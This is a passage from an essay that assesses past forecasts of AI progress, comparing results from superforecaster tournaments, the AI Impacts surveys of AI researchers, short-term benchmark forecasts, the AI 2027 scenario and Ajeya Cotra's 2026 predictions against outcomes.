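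The superforecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the total was about 10,000. The experts were even more optimistic about both. People therefore underestimated AI because of something about AI, not because they were pessimistic about technology in general. One plausible difference is that a hydrogen plant needs steel, permits and cheap power at every site, while a company that has trained a better model can copy it for almost nothing.

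Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the very simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or that the recent trend continues. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. I would not make too much of this, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. It doesn't show that extending the recent trend would have predicted the olympiad result.

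### What AI researchers expected

A longer record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016. The team surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey.

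Each researcher estimated when certain tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. They were instructed to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to, so they were forecasting only what would be technically possible. However, their forecasts can be checked only against what someone has actually built.

The median dates below come from Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay of June 2023 that compares the first two surveys.

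| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Feasible in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Done in 2021 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Done in 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not done by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Demonstrations, not yet dependable work |
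| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | In 2026 a robot beat Bolt's time over 100 metres |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Very likely feasible, given perfect olympiad scores in 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Many new results in 2026, with people often choosing the problems |

At first the 2016 forecasts looked excellent. Alexander found that six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, when the researchers had expected about nine. He also gave them a Brier score, the average of

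(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so they seem to have known something about which tasks would come first. Their mistakes had a pattern, though. Text and programming came faster than they expected, and games and robotics slower.

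The 2022 survey did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. None could yet have been late, because he marked the forecasts in June 2023 and the earliest forecast date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. With 32 well-judged forecasts, we would expect about three such surprises at most. Some milestones had been reached before the survey. A program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel still forecast 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the panel had put four to ten years away.

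Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right, not a particular date. A researcher who always says "six years" about a problem that seems hard but not hopeless would predict 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the problem is solved in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, even though the researcher reasoned the same way both times. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and always giving the same number of years. The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly luck.

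### The tasks that researchers put last

By late 2026, the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In the 2016 survey, only three of the 32 milestones had a median forecast of 30 years or more: proving publishable theorems, matching the best Putnam contestants and writing a bestseller. Very few people can do any of these, so the ranking fits Erdil's account of how people misjudge difficulty.

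The 2023 panel still thought much the same way. It expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in three years, while robots still can't do laundry reliably. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues noted that the panel expected a bestselling machine-written novel about 20 years before either kind of mathematics, a lead that the early proof has made impossible.

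A strict reader could count both milestones as unmet. The survey question required a machine to solve the famous problem with no further help from people, but Alpöge guided Claude for months. The milestone for publishable theorems also includes deciding what to prove, and doing so routinely. Even so, it is hard to believe that unaided success is more than 20 years away.

Researchers also thought their own work would be among the last to be automated. Asked in 2023 to name a job that machines would be slow to take over, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). The 2016 panel expected machines to take over truck driving in 10 to 13 years, surgery in 31 to 46 and AI research in 80 to 124, depending on where the respondents had studied. It is reasonable to put AI research last, since machines that could do it might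 quickly learn to do everything else. That would explain the order but not a gap of several decades after surgery, and vanity seems a likelier reason for at least part of that gap.

### How the wording changed the answers

Some respondents gave the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a certain year. The two sets of answers should agree. Levermore points out that for a song good enough to reach the American top 40, the median respondent put the 50% date ten years away, but those asked for the probability at ten years gave 27.5%. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 2023 panel's date was 17 years away with one wording and 34 with the other.

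The gap between forecasts for "every task" and "all occupations" was even larger. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years and be able to do every job within 122. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The questions differed in small ways that may have mattered. Respondents were asked about all occupations only after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. But a gap of about 70 years suggests that many had no settled opinion.

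Errors of a few years in the table therefore mean very little, but the error about theorems is too large to dismiss. Even if different wording had halved the 2016 estimate of 50 years, the predicted date would still have been 2041.

### Forecasts for the next year or two

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI graded the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI. They were an optimistic group, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

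| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches an expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
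| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the misses came from guesses about what companies would do. Many forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so their forecasts were too slow. They also expected a very high score on SWE-bench Verified because companies were training hard for it, and that forecast proved too fast. Epoch AI found no good explanation for the SWE-bench miss, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model by then.

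The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The best-known forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded the 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that, overall, the quantities it had predicted moved at about 65% of the expected pace. It had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Seven of the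 15 predictions were about compute, which grew roughly on schedule. The overall pace depends on how the predictions are combined, and counting them all equally gives 75%.

Then, in 2026, progress was faster than most people expected. In April and May, a panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast the length of the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

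The same experts expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. METR's results in November suggest that models may already have done so. Using the factor of 1.82 from METR's older tasks, a horizon of 40 hours at 50% reliability implies about an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks. But the model behind *AI 2027* predicted about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That is nearly four doublings beyond eight hours, or 14 months at the pace METR reported. The calculation is rough because the newer tasks may behave differently, but the experts' forecast seems to have been years too slow and the *AI 2027* forecast about a year too fast.

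### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing the harder one. She graded these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence on 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |
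| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised expert at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival standard: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |

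If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December. By mid-August two certainly were, and there was a good case that two more were. Cotra thought mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. She estimated that overall progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although people she respected had told her in January that she was too optimistic.

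Planning a wedding remained difficult for AI. An agent can write to a caterer, but a wedding takes months of such messages, with nonrefundable deposits and guests who change their minds. Cotra expected AI's weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter a great deal there. She was sure she would have heard if AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because people would pay for that.

She added that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Other lists of forecasts have the same bias, because a forecast can be scored only if its question has a definite answer. The record therefore includes too many well-specified tasks, such as olympiad problems, and too few that are hard to specify, such as planning a wedding. This probably exaggerates how much forecasters, on the whole, underestimated AI progress.

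### Sorting the errors by cause

The table sets out the likeliest cause of each main error, along with any explanation that somebody had published before the result was known.

| Likely cause | Forecasts that were too slow | Forecasts that were too fast | Published beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of data | Essays and answering questions (2022) | Folding laundry (2016) | Work on how language models improve with text and compute; Moravec's warning about movement, though not about data |
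| Automatic checking | Olympiad and research mathematics | | Wei and Karpathy in 2025, in time for the results of 2026 only |
| Reliability | | Self-driving cars | Kalra and Paddock in 2016, on the difficulty of proving safety |
| Cost of computation | | Chess (1957) | Little that was specific |
| Human assumptions | Go, theorems, automating AI research | Translation by dictionary and rules | Moravec in 1988; Erdil in 2024 |

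In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that to translate "the box was in the pen", a machine must know that the pen is a child's playpen, because a box won't fit inside a writing pen. He thought it absurd to expect a machine to have such knowledge. He was right about the methods of his day but too pessimistic about later ones, since language models learned much of this knowledge from text.

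A table like this is far too easy to fill in after the fact. Suppose each of the five causes independently has a 40% chance of seeming to fit any given error, whether or not it contributed to that error. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If robots had arrived first, people could have explained that simulators supply endless practice and that anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. They could also have blamed a stall in mathematics on having too few formal proofs to train on.

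Explanations that came before the result deserve more weight, and by that standard human assumptions do matter. Moravec's book had been in print for 28 years when the 2016 panel forecast laundry for 2021 and publishable theorems for 2066. The evidence about language models was also public about two months before the tournament and the second survey began in 2022. Alexander describes how users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their date for general AI much earlier that April, after Google showed that a larger model trained on more powerful computers kept improving. But those users' forecasts were unsteady. They had cut about 20 years from their estimate after an earlier model, GPT-3, and then added 15 back for no obvious reason.

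None of the published explanations predicted when the mathematical results of 2026 would arrive. The 2016 panel could have used Moravec's and Erdil's arguments, or Wei's law, to move theorems ahead of laundry. But a researcher who accepted all of these could still have forecast 2040 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2060 for laundry, which would have put them in the right order but dated the first 14 years too late.
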